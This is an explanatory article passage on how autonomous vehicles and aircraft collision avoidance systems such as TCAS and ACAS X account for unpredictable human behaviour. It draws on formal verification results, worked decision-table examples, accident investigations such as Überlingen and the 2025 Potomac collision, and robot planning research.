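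The standard sets a minimum list of assumptions and expects regulators or manufacturers to refine them, as *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) explains. It does not define what counts as passing in a given situation. IEEE's working group excludes prediction and perception errors from the standard's scope and warns that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), advises developers on finding and checking suitable values.

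In January 2022, as the standard was being completed, the working group knew of only two such values that regulators had supplied. Germany let automated vehicles assume that a vehicle in front would brake at no more than 10 meters per second squared. A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping classed any braking by the system above 5 meters per second squared as an emergency maneuver. Where no regulator has set a value, the manufacturer has to choose one, which affects both how safe its cars are and how quickly they get through traffic.

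Data can inform the choice, but the result depends heavily on their source. In *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) applied the IEEE method to almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany. They took the most extreme value in each situation as the limit. Across 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking by the front vehicle was 2.0 meters per second squared, a fifth of the German figure.

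If a designer used that value in the example above, with the rear car braking at 4, a gap of 1.5 meters would count as safe at 45 mph. (The RSS formula itself gives zero, because it is derived for a front car that can brake harder than the one behind.) Nobody braked hard on the campus during those three hours, but that is weak evidence about what drivers will do elsewhere. Even on the same campus, the next driver has a 1 in 329 chance of braking harder than everyone in the sample, so a large fleet would meet such drivers every day. That probability follows from the ranking argument behind conformal prediction.

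The definition also makes foreseeability depend on how much a company has driven. A behavior that occurs once in 10 million miles may never appear in a small company's tests, so the company could not measure its rate, but Waymo would have encountered it about 20 times in 200 million miles. This is a good argument for sharing data on rare behavior.

More data would not settle every question. RSS permits assertive driving and forbids aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) argues that the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. Two cities with the same data on how often pedestrians run into the road could reasonably disagree about how much delay to accept to protect them.

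### An intruder that can do anything within limits

Designers of aircraft collision avoidance systems have had a similar debate about which assumptions to make. ACAS X, which the FAA developed to succeed TCAS II, instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. It picks each instruction from a large table of scores that engineers optimized using the probabilities of what each aircraft might do. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked a development version of the table against a proof.

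Researchers first worked out a "safe region" for each resolution advisory. If the intruder is in that region when the system issues the advisory, and the pilot follows it, there can be no near mid-air collision. They then compared these regions with the system's table of advisories at about 649 billion points, allowing pilots 3 seconds to respond. At 2.3% of the points, or about 15 billion, the table's choice was not provably safe although another choice was. The other 97.7% include points where no available advisory could be proved safe.

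In one counterexample, the intruder was 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher. The ownship was climbing at 3,000 feet per minute and the intruder was descending at the same rate, so they would have passed through the same altitude well before they closed the horizontal distance. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot obeyed at once, the ownship leveled off in the intruder's path, and an NMAC followed about 20 seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to the table's poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving it.

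Many of the 15 billion points are probably less alarming than this one. The proof required each instruction to remain safe forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a stronger or opposite one later. The comparison also left out corrections that the system makes in flight. More seriously, the proof could also understate the danger, because it assumed that the intruder would fly in a straight line at constant speed.

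*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed that assumption by treating the encounter as a game. The ownship wins if it avoids an NMAC, and the intruder may make any moves within set limits. A confused pilot who climbs when the ownship climbs can do as much harm as a hostile one.

In the main version, the ownship picks a vertical acceleration, and the intruder can then change its own as often as it likes, up to a limit $c$. The ownship can't detect these changes directly, because ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. The winning strategy allows for the worst case by adding $c$ to the ownship's acceleration. ACAS X assumes a pilot will follow most instructions with an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, $g/4$, so the ownship accelerates at $g/4 + c$ until the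 two aircraft are separating at the advised rate, and then at $c$ to maintain that rate. Whatever the intruder does, the vertical gap grows at least as fast as it would have if the intruder had flown straight, so the old safe regions still apply, provided the ownship can accelerate that hard.

In the head-on example, suppose the two aircraft are level at the same height, closing at 300 knots, and the ownship is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the intruder stays level, the ownship needs about 5.6 seconds to gain the 100 feet that would prevent an NMAC, so it must start climbing when they are 1 kilometer apart. If the intruder also accelerates upward at $g/4$ the whole time, it will be climbing at about 2,700 feet per minute by the end, and the ownship will need a climb rate of 4,200. ACAS X never commands a climb of more than 2,500 feet per minute, and a typical light aircraft can't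 manage even that. The model limits the ownship's vertical acceleration but not its climb rate, so its winning strategy may be impossible to fly against an intruder that keeps accelerating upward.

The result has other limits. In a separate model, the intruder can vary the horizontal closing speed but cannot turn around and chase the ownship. The intruder never has vertical and horizontal freedom in the same model, and the ownship never turns. The intruder must also be less maneuverable than the ownship, since no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. This could be a problem for a slow delivery drone that meets a helicopter. Cleaveland and colleagues found no counterexamples to their theorems, as expected for theorems checked by computer. The counterexamples in the earlier work were mismatches between the table and a proof.

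### When every path looks unsafe

These proofs involve one other party at a time. In a crowd, the reachable sets of many people merge until they cover the street. If pedestrians stand 2 meters from each side of a car's path and could walk at 1.8 meters per second, their sets close off the path after 1.1 seconds. If the planner requires a path that is clear for the next 3 seconds, the car will not move.

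This is again the freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named in 2010. They argued that better predictions of each individual would not solve it, because a dense crowd may contain no gap wide enough for the robot. People get through crowds because others make room for them. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles leaves this out, so it finds no path even when people would make room for the robot.

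The same thing happens in dense traffic. At 10 meters per second (22 mph), with the first set of braking figures, RSS requires a gap of 14 meters. To merge, a 5-meter car needs that much room both in front and behind, or 33 meters in all. If the cars in the next lane are 15 meters apart, it will wait until the traffic thins out. Bernhard (2022), in *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that human drivers in dense traffic often keep less distance than physics would require and rely on each other to react.

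One remedy is to include these reactions in the plan. If the driver behind the gap slows by 2 meters per second, the gap grows from 15 to 33 meters in 9 seconds. Bernhard's planner uses several hypotheses about how the other drivers might behave, updates the probability of each as it observes the drivers, and searches through possible sequences of moves. The designer sets the maximum share of time the car may spend closer to others than the safe distance. In simulated dense traffic, this planner did better than other planners that model reactions. The designer can understand and adjust the limit, but it no longer rules out collisions, and its reliability depends on whether the hypotheses include what the driver actually does. Bernhard restricts the idea to speeds below 50 kilometers per hour (31 mph), at which crashes tend to be less severe.

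Tighter assumptions also make many paths available again. For example, the planner might assume that drivers stay in their lanes and that people at the curb walk instead of sprinting. The proof still holds, but the danger moves to the cases the assumptions exclude. This approach is suitable when the excluded behavior is rare and easy to notice early, such as a car drifting out of its lane. It is less suitable near schools, where children may run without warning.

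A third answer is to assume the worst, but only for the time the car needs to stop. This is how the conservative car on the example street could creep forward at 5 mph. From that speed it stops in a third of a second, and a person walking at 1.8 meters per second covers about 60 centimeters in that time. So in a crowd, the car can move whenever the space just ahead and about a meter to either side is empty, then check again a tenth of a second later. People who notice it moving may step aside, but its safety doesn't depend on that. The car has to go slowly, because a faster car must look further ahead and so needs a larger clear area.

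Cleaveland and colleagues describe a comparable way for aircraft to keep an escape available. They call an instruction "safeable" if it is safe already or if a later instruction can still make it safe. This lets ACAS X begin with a mild instruction, such as "do not descend", as long as a strong climb or descent would still work a few seconds later. Without that option, it would have to issue strong instructions early and often, and pilots might begin to ignore them. Their proof covers an intruder that maneuvers vertically. An escape is harder to guarantee for a fixed-wing aircraft than for a car, because a car can stop, while the aircraft's last maneuver has to stay safe for as long as the intruder is near.

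## Can it keep optimizing if human unpredictability is part of the calculation?

An aircraft can't always escape the worst maneuver an intruder could make, but few intruders make it. The software can instead weight each possible movement by its probability and choose the action with the best expected outcome. Airliners offer a good test of this policy because engineers first built a collision avoidance system around a single forecast, saw how pilots departed from it, and then designed a successor around probabilities.

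### One forecast and a five-second pilot

The older system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which began flying on airliners in 1990. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how it works. TCAS sends radio signals once a second to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, altitude and rough direction. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the lines come too close, TCAS issues a traffic advisory ("traffic, traffic") 20 to 48 seconds before the predicted collision, so the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory (RA) 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision.

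TCAS selects the resolution advisory (RA) in two steps, first choosing between climbing and descending. For each direction, it calculates the path its own aircraft would follow if the pilot did nothing for 5 seconds and then accelerated at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. The calculation assumes that the intruder continues in a straight line. TCAS picks the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap when the aircraft are closest.

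The second step is to choose the strength of the maneuver. TCAS compares several vertical speeds in the chosen direction and picks the one that needs the smallest change while still leaving a large enough gap, such as 400 feet. An aircraft already descending at 1,000 feet per minute may only need to slow its descent to 500. TCAS never recommends a turn, because it can't measure the intruder's direction accurately enough to choose between left and right.

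Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, and one pilot gets an RA to climb 25 seconds before they would meet. A pilot who responds as the designers assumed will gain about 460 feet by then, while one who takes 10 seconds to react will gain about 335. TCAS can strengthen or reverse its advice as the encounter develops, but the version in use in the early 2000s kept projecting the aircraft's path as if the pilot were obeying, even if the pilot was descending.

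### What pilots did instead

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory recorded 1,725 TCAS resolution advisories (instructions to pilots for avoiding a collision) around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006. When TCAS told pilots to climb, only 13% responded as quickly and strongly as its designers had assumed. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction.

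Some of the pilots who moved the wrong way had probably seen the intruder and judged that they didn't need to climb. They may often have been right, since aircraft near Boston regularly pass close to each other safely in good weather. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (Lee and Wolpert, 2011) reports that pilots say they weigh an RA against their instruments and what they can see outside. Avoiding a collision comes first, but they also dislike leaving their course for a false alarm, and they tend to obey when they are unsure. So the 87% who departed from the assumed response were not all careless, but the calculation behind their RAs still relied on a wrong prediction of what they would do.

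An error of this kind contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, on July 1, 2002. A Russian Tu-154 passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 were cruising at 36,000 feet on a collision course. Forty-three seconds before impact, an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS told the same crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

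TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice, telling the Russian crew, who were already descending, to descend and the DHL crew to climb. Under the rules at the time, only the aircraft with the lower transponder address, the Russian one, could start a reversal. Its TCAS kept calculating its path as if the crew were climbing as instructed. On that path the two aircraft would miss each other, so it did not calculate a need to reverse until the last few seconds. Giving the DHL aircraft the lower address would probably not have helped, because another rule blocked reversals when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically.

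Eurocontrol, Europe's air traffic organization, then looked for similar events and found ten in which a pilot flew opposite to an RA, TCAS did not reverse, and a collision or near miss followed. It estimated that such events happened more than 50 times a year in Europe and might cause a collision every four years. Researchers working for Eurocontrol proposed that TCAS check whether its own aircraft was following the RA and, if not, use the aircraft's actual vertical speed. They also proposed dropping the 100-foot rule.

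Lincoln Laboratory simulated the proposal in encounters where one of two pilots did not follow the RA. The vertical gap grew in 92% of the encounters whose outcome changed. The proposal prevented a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 22% of them and caused one in 2%. Engineers later modified TCAS to handle this situation, but *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) argues that making it robust in general required a different design. A rule written after Überlingen covers pilots who do what the Russian crew did, but other unexpected behavior may need another rule.

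### A table solved backward

ACAS X, whose table of scores the previous section described, has a different design. Its designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action taken. The model has four parts.

The *state* describes the encounter at one moment. For climb and descend advice, it consists of the altitude difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory, and the time left until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Using only that time to represent horizontal motion keeps the table small enough to calculate. The *actions* are the possible RAs and the option of issuing none. The *costs* are very high for an NMAC and much lower for issuing, strengthening or reversing an RA.

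Human unpredictability enters through the *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each possible next state. As Katz and colleagues explain, the intruder accelerates up or down at random, following a bell curve centered on zero, so it will most likely keep its present vertical speed. The ownship's pilot responds after a random delay, with the same chance of starting each second until they do. If that chance were 20%, the average delay would be 5 seconds, the same as in TCAS, but about one pilot in nine would still not have responded after 10 seconds.

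The score of an action is its immediate cost plus the expected cost of everything that follows, as long as every later choice is the best one available. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, give the equation in terms of rewards. In terms of costs, and without discounting later ones, it is

$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

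Here $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of action $a$ in state $s$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that it leads to state $s'$. The equation depends on the scores of later states, so the computer starts at the moment of possible collision, where the costs are known, and works backward in time. This accounts for every possible path without listing them one by one. The version that Kochenderfer and colleagues described in 2012 had up to 10 million states, and an ordinary desktop computer solved it in about 10 minutes. The aircraft carries the finished table and only has to look up scores in flight.

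### A table small enough to solve by hand

In a toy version, the state is the ownship's height above the intruder, in whole steps, and the number of moves left before they meet. If the height difference is zero when they meet, they collide, and the penalty is 1,000. On each move, the intruder changes the difference by −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The ownship can wait, which has no penalty, or climb, which adds 1 to the difference and has a penalty of 10 for the alert. It can also descend, which subtracts 1 and has the same penalty as climbing, but descending is never the better choice when the ownship is above the intruder.

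With one move left and a difference of 1, waiting leaves a 25% chance of collision, for an expected penalty of 250. Climbing carries a penalty of 10 and makes a collision impossible. At a difference of 0, waiting has an expected penalty of 500, while climbing has an expected penalty of 260, made up of 10 for the alert and 250 for the remaining risk. At a difference of 2, no collision can happen, so waiting carries no penalty.

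These results are enough to solve the move before. At a difference of 2 with two moves left, waiting has a 25% chance of leading to a difference of 1, where the best action costs 10:

$$0.25 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0 = 2.5$$

Alerting would cost 10, so it is better to wait. At a difference of 1, waiting costs

$$0.25 \times 260 + 0.5 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 0 = 70$$

Climbing costs 10 now and has a 25% chance of requiring another climb, so its expected cost is 12.5. The ownship should climb. The same steps give the rest of the table, which shows the best action and its expected cost.

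| Height above intruder | 4 moves left | 3 moves left | 2 moves left | 1 move left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | Wait, 1.4 | Wait, 0.6 | Wait, 0 | Wait, 0 |
| 2 steps | Wait, 5.9 | Wait, 4.4 | Wait, 2.5 | Wait, 0 |
| 1 step | Climb, 15.9 | Climb, 14.4 | Climb, 12.5 | Climb, 10 |
| 0 steps | Wait, 25.6 | Climb or descend, 36.9 | Climb or descend, 80 | Climb or descend, 260 |

With four moves left, the ownship should climb when it is one step above the intruder but wait when they are level, which makes the lower left cell look like a mistake. Waiting is better because the intruder may soon drift up or down, which would make clear which way the ownship should go. Choosing now carries a penalty of 27.5, slightly more than waiting. Katz and colleagues found the same gap in a more realistic example. When both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same height, it can be better to delay the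 alert until it is clear which one will end up higher.

An unreliable pilot changes when the system should alert. Suppose a pilot who gets an alert has a 50% chance of responding on each move. At a difference of 2 with two moves left, the expected penalty is 33.8 for waiting and 26.9 for alerting, so the system should alert a move earlier than it would for a pilot who always responds. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer) extended the design of ACAS X in this way, because a table optimized for pilots who always respond on schedule becomes less safe when they don't.

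Sensors add a second kind of uncertainty because their readings don't give the present state exactly. ACAS X therefore averages each action's score over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the toy example with two moves left, suppose there is a 70% chance that the difference is 2 and a 30% chance that it is 1. Waiting scores $0.7 \times 2.5 + 0.3 \times 70$, or 22.8, and climbing scores $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 12.5$, or 10.8. Lower is better, so the ownship should climb, even though waiting is the right choice in the more likely state. Climbing is the better choice whenever the chance of the smaller difference is above about 12%.

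TCAS, by contrast, works from a single estimate of where the intruder is and withholds a resolution advisory if that estimate is too uncertain. This avoids advice based on bad data, but giving no advice may be more dangerous.

### Keeping two aircraft from making the same choice

If both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, one should climb while the other descends. In principle, the two systems could share all their sensor data and calculate the best pair of maneuvers. TCAS and ACAS X use a simpler method that lets old and new equipment work together. The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The second aircraft then chooses from the remaining options. ACAS X enforces this by adding a very large penalty to the forbidden actions.

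Turns are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn the same way, for example to the right, but when one overtakes the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross, the best combination of turns depends on the details of the encounter. The version of ACAS X for large drones therefore has a second table, calculated the same way as the first, that the leader uses to choose its message.

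Coordination removes much of the uncertainty about the other aircraft, but only if its pilot obeys. Kuchar and Drumm report simulations of European encounters in which both aircraft had TCAS. The risk of an NMAC fell to about 2% of what it would have been without TCAS when both pilots followed their RAs, but only to 23% when one of them did not respond.

Ignoring an RA is less dangerous than flying opposite to it, because the other aircraft can still avoid the collision by following its own RA. At Überlingen, following the RA made things worse for the DHL crew, because it sent them down while the Russian aircraft was also descending. ACAS X should cope better with a pilot who flies opposite to an RA. The state includes the ownship's actual vertical speed, so if a pilot told to climb descends instead, after a few seconds the table gives the scores for a descending aircraft. The random delay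 also means that ACAS X never treats a pilot's obedience as certain. But its reversals still need a few seconds to work, and a pilot who has disobeyed one RA may disobey the next.

Remote control can have a similar effect. Kuchar and Drumm describe simulations of TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large US Air Force drone whose pilot is on the ground. The risk rose sharply once the delay in responding exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With longer delays, TCAS could make a collision more likely than having no system. Remote pilots often take more than 15 seconds when they consult air traffic control, as described in the section on human supervisors. An automatic response removes this delay and the doubt about whether the pilot will obey.

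### When the probabilities are wrong

The best argument for optimizing is that it provides the most safety for a given number of alerts. In the toy example, an ownship two steps above the intruder with two moves left could climb at once, or wait and climb only if the intruder comes closer. Neither choice leads to a collision, but waiting avoids the alert three times out of four. A planner that guards against every possible movement cannot weigh an unlikely danger against the disadvantages of reacting. In the previous section, that approach required a climb of 4,200 feet per minute, which the ownship may be unable to fly.

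Lee and Wolpert point out that a pilot can rationally ignore an alarm that is probably false, so pilots may learn to disobey a system that alerts too often. TCAS has this problem in busy airspace. Around Boston, it issued about one resolution advisory for every 116 flight hours, roughly ten times the rate near European airports, partly because US controllers let pilots keep apart by eye in good weather. According to Katz and colleagues, ACAS X greatly reduced unwanted alerts of this kind.

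The method also suits aircraft better than cars. An airliner usually meets one intruder at a time and has only a handful of vertical maneuvers available. With several intruders, ACAS X scores each action against each intruder separately and picks the action whose worst score is least bad. A car may have 20 pedestrians around it, all of whom can react to it and to each other. If each could be in just ten positions, there would be $10^{20}$ combinations, far too many for a table. A car's planner has to calculate during the drive and can examine only a small sample of possible futures.

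Either way, the quality of the result depends on how accurate the assumed probabilities are. In the toy table, the intruder never moves more than one step at a time. Suppose real intruders move two steps closer on 5% of moves and one step closer on 20%, instead of one step closer on 25%. With a difference of 2 and two moves left, the original table still recommends waiting and puts the chance of a collision at zero. The true chance is about 4.5%. A table recalculated with the correct probabilities would recommend climbing immediately, which would cut the chance to 0.25%. Nothing in the original table indicates the error, because its calculation includes no two-step moves.

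Better data can correct an error like this, but only if they describe the right encounters. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, note that the models of pilot response then in use treated all encounters alike, so simulations could underestimate the risk where pilots were less likely to respond. For example, suppose pilots follow 80% of RAs overall but only 50% when they believe they can see the intruder. A simulation that used 80% throughout would predict 20 failures to respond in every 100 of those encounters, when there would be 50. These encounters may also be some of the most dangerous, since a pilot who is looking at the wrong aircraft doesn't know that the RA is right.

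The probabilities can also change in response to the system. If ACAS X issues fewer unnecessary alerts than TCAS, pilots may come to trust it and respond more often than they did around Boston. If engineers then rely on that trust and add alerts for less urgent situations, compliance may fall again. Monitoring real RAs can reveal these changes, but only after pilots have flown with the system for some time.

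The penalties for alerts and collisions are also a matter of judgment. In the toy example, the penalty for an alert is a hundredth of the penalty for a collision. If it were more than an eighth, waiting would be the better choice with two moves left, even at a difference of 1. Engineers have to set this ratio by weighing safety against disruption, and data on pilots can't determine it.

### Washington, January 2025

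On the night of January 29, 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet landing at Reagan National Airport collided over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft (NTSB, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River*, 2026). The jet's collision avoidance system, TCAS II, did not issue a resolution advisory, the alert that tells pilots how to climb or descend to avoid a collision.

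The helicopter was following a route down the river that crossed the approach to runway 33. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy (2026) describes how the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet two minutes before the collision. The crew answered that they had it in sight and would keep clear of it by eye, though five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark. About 17 seconds before the collision, the controller told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked the instruction.

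The NTSB concluded that the controller had probably not expected a conflict, because helicopter pilots near the airport routinely and successfully kept clear of other aircraft by eye. The controller had, in effect, predicted what this crew would do from what usually happened, and the prediction was wrong because the crew had not spotted the jet in time. An alarm had sounded in the tower, but controllers heard such alarms often. Investigators could hear it behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the 30 minutes before the collision. According to research cited by the NTSB, an estimated 81% to 87% of these alarms are unnecessary.

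The jet's TCAS issued a traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, when the jet was about 450 feet above the ground. The airline had trained its pilots not to maneuver on a traffic advisory alone. Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that TCAS II does not issue RAs below 900 feet when an aircraft is descending. Engineers chose that limit to reduce unnecessary alerts near the ground, and Wagner found that the system had worked as designed. In the toy table, the limit would be an infinite penalty for issuing an RA below 900 feet, so no probability of collision would be high enough to trigger one.

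A better calculation alone would therefore not have produced a resolution advisory (RA), which is an instruction to maneuver. The airliner version of ACAS X has the same altitude limits as TCAS. In NTSB simulations of the accident, it gave a traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier than TCAS but no RA. When investigators lowered the limit for RAs to 300 feet, the simulated risk of a near mid-air collision fell by more than 90%. A lower limit would probably also produce more unnecessary RAs during ordinary landings, when pilots are busy and have little height to spare.

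Equipment in the helicopter might also have reduced the risk. Broderick reports in *NTSB Spotlights Weaknesses In FAA And Army Helo Ops* that Black Hawks of this model commonly flew near the airport with no collision avoidance system or traffic display. A version of ACAS X for helicopters, ACAS Xr, is still in development. In simulations, putting an early version in the helicopter cut the risk of an NMAC by more than half, without any change to the jet's limits. The NTSB recommended work on both the altitude limits and ACAS Xr. But its statement of probable cause, which Skores quotes for CNN, begins with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. At the route's recommended maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter on the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a landing jet, which is within the vertical limit for an NMAC even if everyone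 does what the route's designers intended.

A helicopter can hover, but changing speed helps little in the last moments before a collision, as the first section explained. Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues simulated encounters between a hovering aircraft and an intruder with no collision avoidance system. Advice to change speed left 21% of the original risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), while advice to climb or descend left 3%.

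## Can it become cautious only when its predictions fail?

A machine can move efficiently while people behave as predicted and leave wider margins when they stop. This is a middle course between guarding against every possible movement and relying on probabilities. It requires the machine to continuously measure how well its model fits each person.

### A number for the model's fit

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave a small drone such a measure. The drone had to cross a room in which a person was walking. Its model assumed that she wanted to reach a known spot by the shortest route, so the cost $C(u)$ of an action $u$ depended on how much walking it involved. The probability of the action was

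$$P(u) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C(u)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{-\beta\, C(u')}}$$

where the sum covers every action open to her. When $\beta$ is large, she almost always takes the cheapest action. When it is zero, all actions are equally likely and the model says nothing about where she will go.

Researchers traditionally call $\beta$ the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues call it *model confidence*, because a person can have a good reason for a movement that the drone's model leaves out, such as avoiding spilled coffee. Each time the person moves, the drone uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each value of $\beta$. It multiplies that probability by how likely the value made the movement, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

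Suppose the only actions are a direct step, with a penalty of 0, and a sidestep, with a penalty of 2. The software assigns a 90% probability to $\beta$ being 2 and a 10% probability to it being 0.1. The chance of a sidestep is 1.8% if $\beta$ is 2 and 45% if it is 0.1. Averaging these chances, weighted by the probability of each $\beta$, gives a predicted chance of about 6%.

She then sidesteps. This was 25 times likelier under the low value, so the probability of low confidence jumps from 10% to

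$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.45}{0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.018} \approx 74\%$$

The predicted chance of another sidestep rises from 6% to 34%, and the chance that her next four steps will all be direct falls from 85% to 31%. The drone therefore has to stay clear of a much larger area, even though it has no information about why she moved. She must then take six direct steps before the probability of low confidence falls back below 10%. The method becomes cautious faster than it relaxes, which is usually safer than the reverse.

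A long run of ordinary behavior could make the estimate too slow to change. After 100 direct steps, it would take 19 sidesteps under plain Bayes' rule for low confidence to become the more likely explanation. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting the probabilities drift back toward equality between measurements, so old evidence fades. If the software replaces 5% of its estimate with an even split after each step, the probability of low confidence never settles below about 5.5%. A single sidestep then raises it to 59%.

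### Sixteen people and a coffee spill

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive version with two versions whose confidence was fixed, one high ($\beta = 10$) and one low ($\beta = 0.05$). All three rejected any point on a path where the predicted probability of a collision exceeded 1%.

When people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about, the three versions performed about equally well. In another set of walks, people went around a coffee spill that was missing from the drone's model. The adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. In the last set, people visited two known goals and then returned to their starting point, which the model did not include as a goal. All three versions kept similar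 distances from the person, but the adaptive one finished several seconds faster.

Surprisingly, constant low confidence did not keep the drone farther away at the spill, possibly because a forecast spread over most of the room barely indicates which side to pass on. The low-confidence drone made large detours, which can lead toward a person as well as away from one.

A real palm-sized drone also flew around a walking person, but the comparison used recordings, so nobody could react to the drone. The drone's planned speed was at most 0.25 meters per second, a quarter of the walking speed in the model, and this kind of drone can hover. A car or a fixed-wing aircraft would have far less time to act on a change in $\beta$.

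The 1% limit also allows paths whose total collision probability is above 1%. To save time, the software uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole path. If the probability is 1% at each of 30 moments, the total could be anywhere from 1% to 30%. Fisac and colleagues accept that this approximation is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it.

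### One first move, several continuations

Model confidence changes the forecast, but the planner still has to choose a path before it is clear what the person will do. *Contingency planning* postpones part of that choice. The machine plans one first move that suits every likely outcome, followed by a separate continuation for each. If $s$ is the first move, $p_k$ the probability that the other party does $k$, and $b_k$ the continuation for that case, the planner solves

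$$\min_{s}\left[J(s) + \sum_k p_k \min_{b_k} J(b_k \mid s)\right]$$

where $J$ is the cost of each part. An ordinary planner has to pick a single continuation for all the cases. Here each case gets its own, but the first move must be the same in all of them, since the machine can't act on information it doesn't have yet.

Suppose a car is making an unprotected left turn, crossing oncoming traffic without a green arrow, and there is a 50% chance that an oncoming driver will yield. Waiting outside the intersection loses 6 seconds whether or not the driver yields. Turning at once loses no time if the driver yields but causes a collision if not, which again counts as a million seconds. The car can also edge into the intersection and stop short of the other driver's path, which loses 1 second if the driver yields and 7 if the driver keeps going.

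Edging forward carries an average penalty of 4 seconds, compared with 6 for waiting and 500,000 for turning at once. It is the best choice whenever the chance of yielding is above one in six. A planner that must fix its whole path in advance can't include this option, so it will always wait outside.

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their planner learned from examples how drivers respond to each other, then planned a response to whatever the other car might do. They compared it with a planner that fixed its own path in advance and one that assumed the other driver would follow the path the planner had planned for them. The table shows how many of 30 runs matched an expert's speed without a near-collision.

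| Planner | Left turns | Overtaking | Right turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency planning | 28 | 27 | 27 |
| Fixed path | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes cooperation | 9 | 12 | 9 |

The fixed-path planner reached its destination in every run but always waited for the other car first. The planner that assumed cooperation had a near-collision whenever the other driver failed to yield. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the learned models are old and the other "drivers" were programs with a few scripted choices. But the fixed-path planner failed because a car can't predict what an undecided driver will do, and better models won't change that.

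Edging forward also gives the other driver a reason to decide. Rhinehart and colleagues call this active contingency, because the car helps bring out the intention it is waiting to observe. A planner that treats the other driver's behavior as independent of its own can't plan to do this.

The machine can wait to commit to a course only while every course is still open to it. A car creeping forward can wait until it has almost reached the other driver's path. But in the earlier head-on example, an aircraft waiting to see whether the intruder will drift up or down has to choose at least 6 seconds before they meet.

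Newer planners keep this structure. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates the movements of all the vehicles together, with a shared short-term segment and separate long-term branches. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* applies the idea to road users hidden from the sensors. In its hopeful branch, nobody emerges from behind the obstruction, and the car commits itself further only as it sees more of the hidden area. The researchers tested it in simulation, planned only the car's speed, and assumed the software correctly detects everything in its line of sight.

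### Setting caution by estimated risk

A planner can also adjust its caution by estimating how badly each action could turn out. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, trained several models of how other vehicles move, each on a different random sample of the same data. Their planner predicts the result of each candidate action with every model and picks the action whose worst predicted result is best.

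Suppose five models score "proceed" at 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9, and "brake" at 3. The worst score for proceeding is 8, which is higher than the 3 for braking, so the car proceeds. In a less familiar situation, the scores for proceeding might be 9, 9, −500, 8 and 9 because one model predicts a collision, so the car brakes. The rule is the same in both cases, but the car is more cautious in the second because the models disagree.

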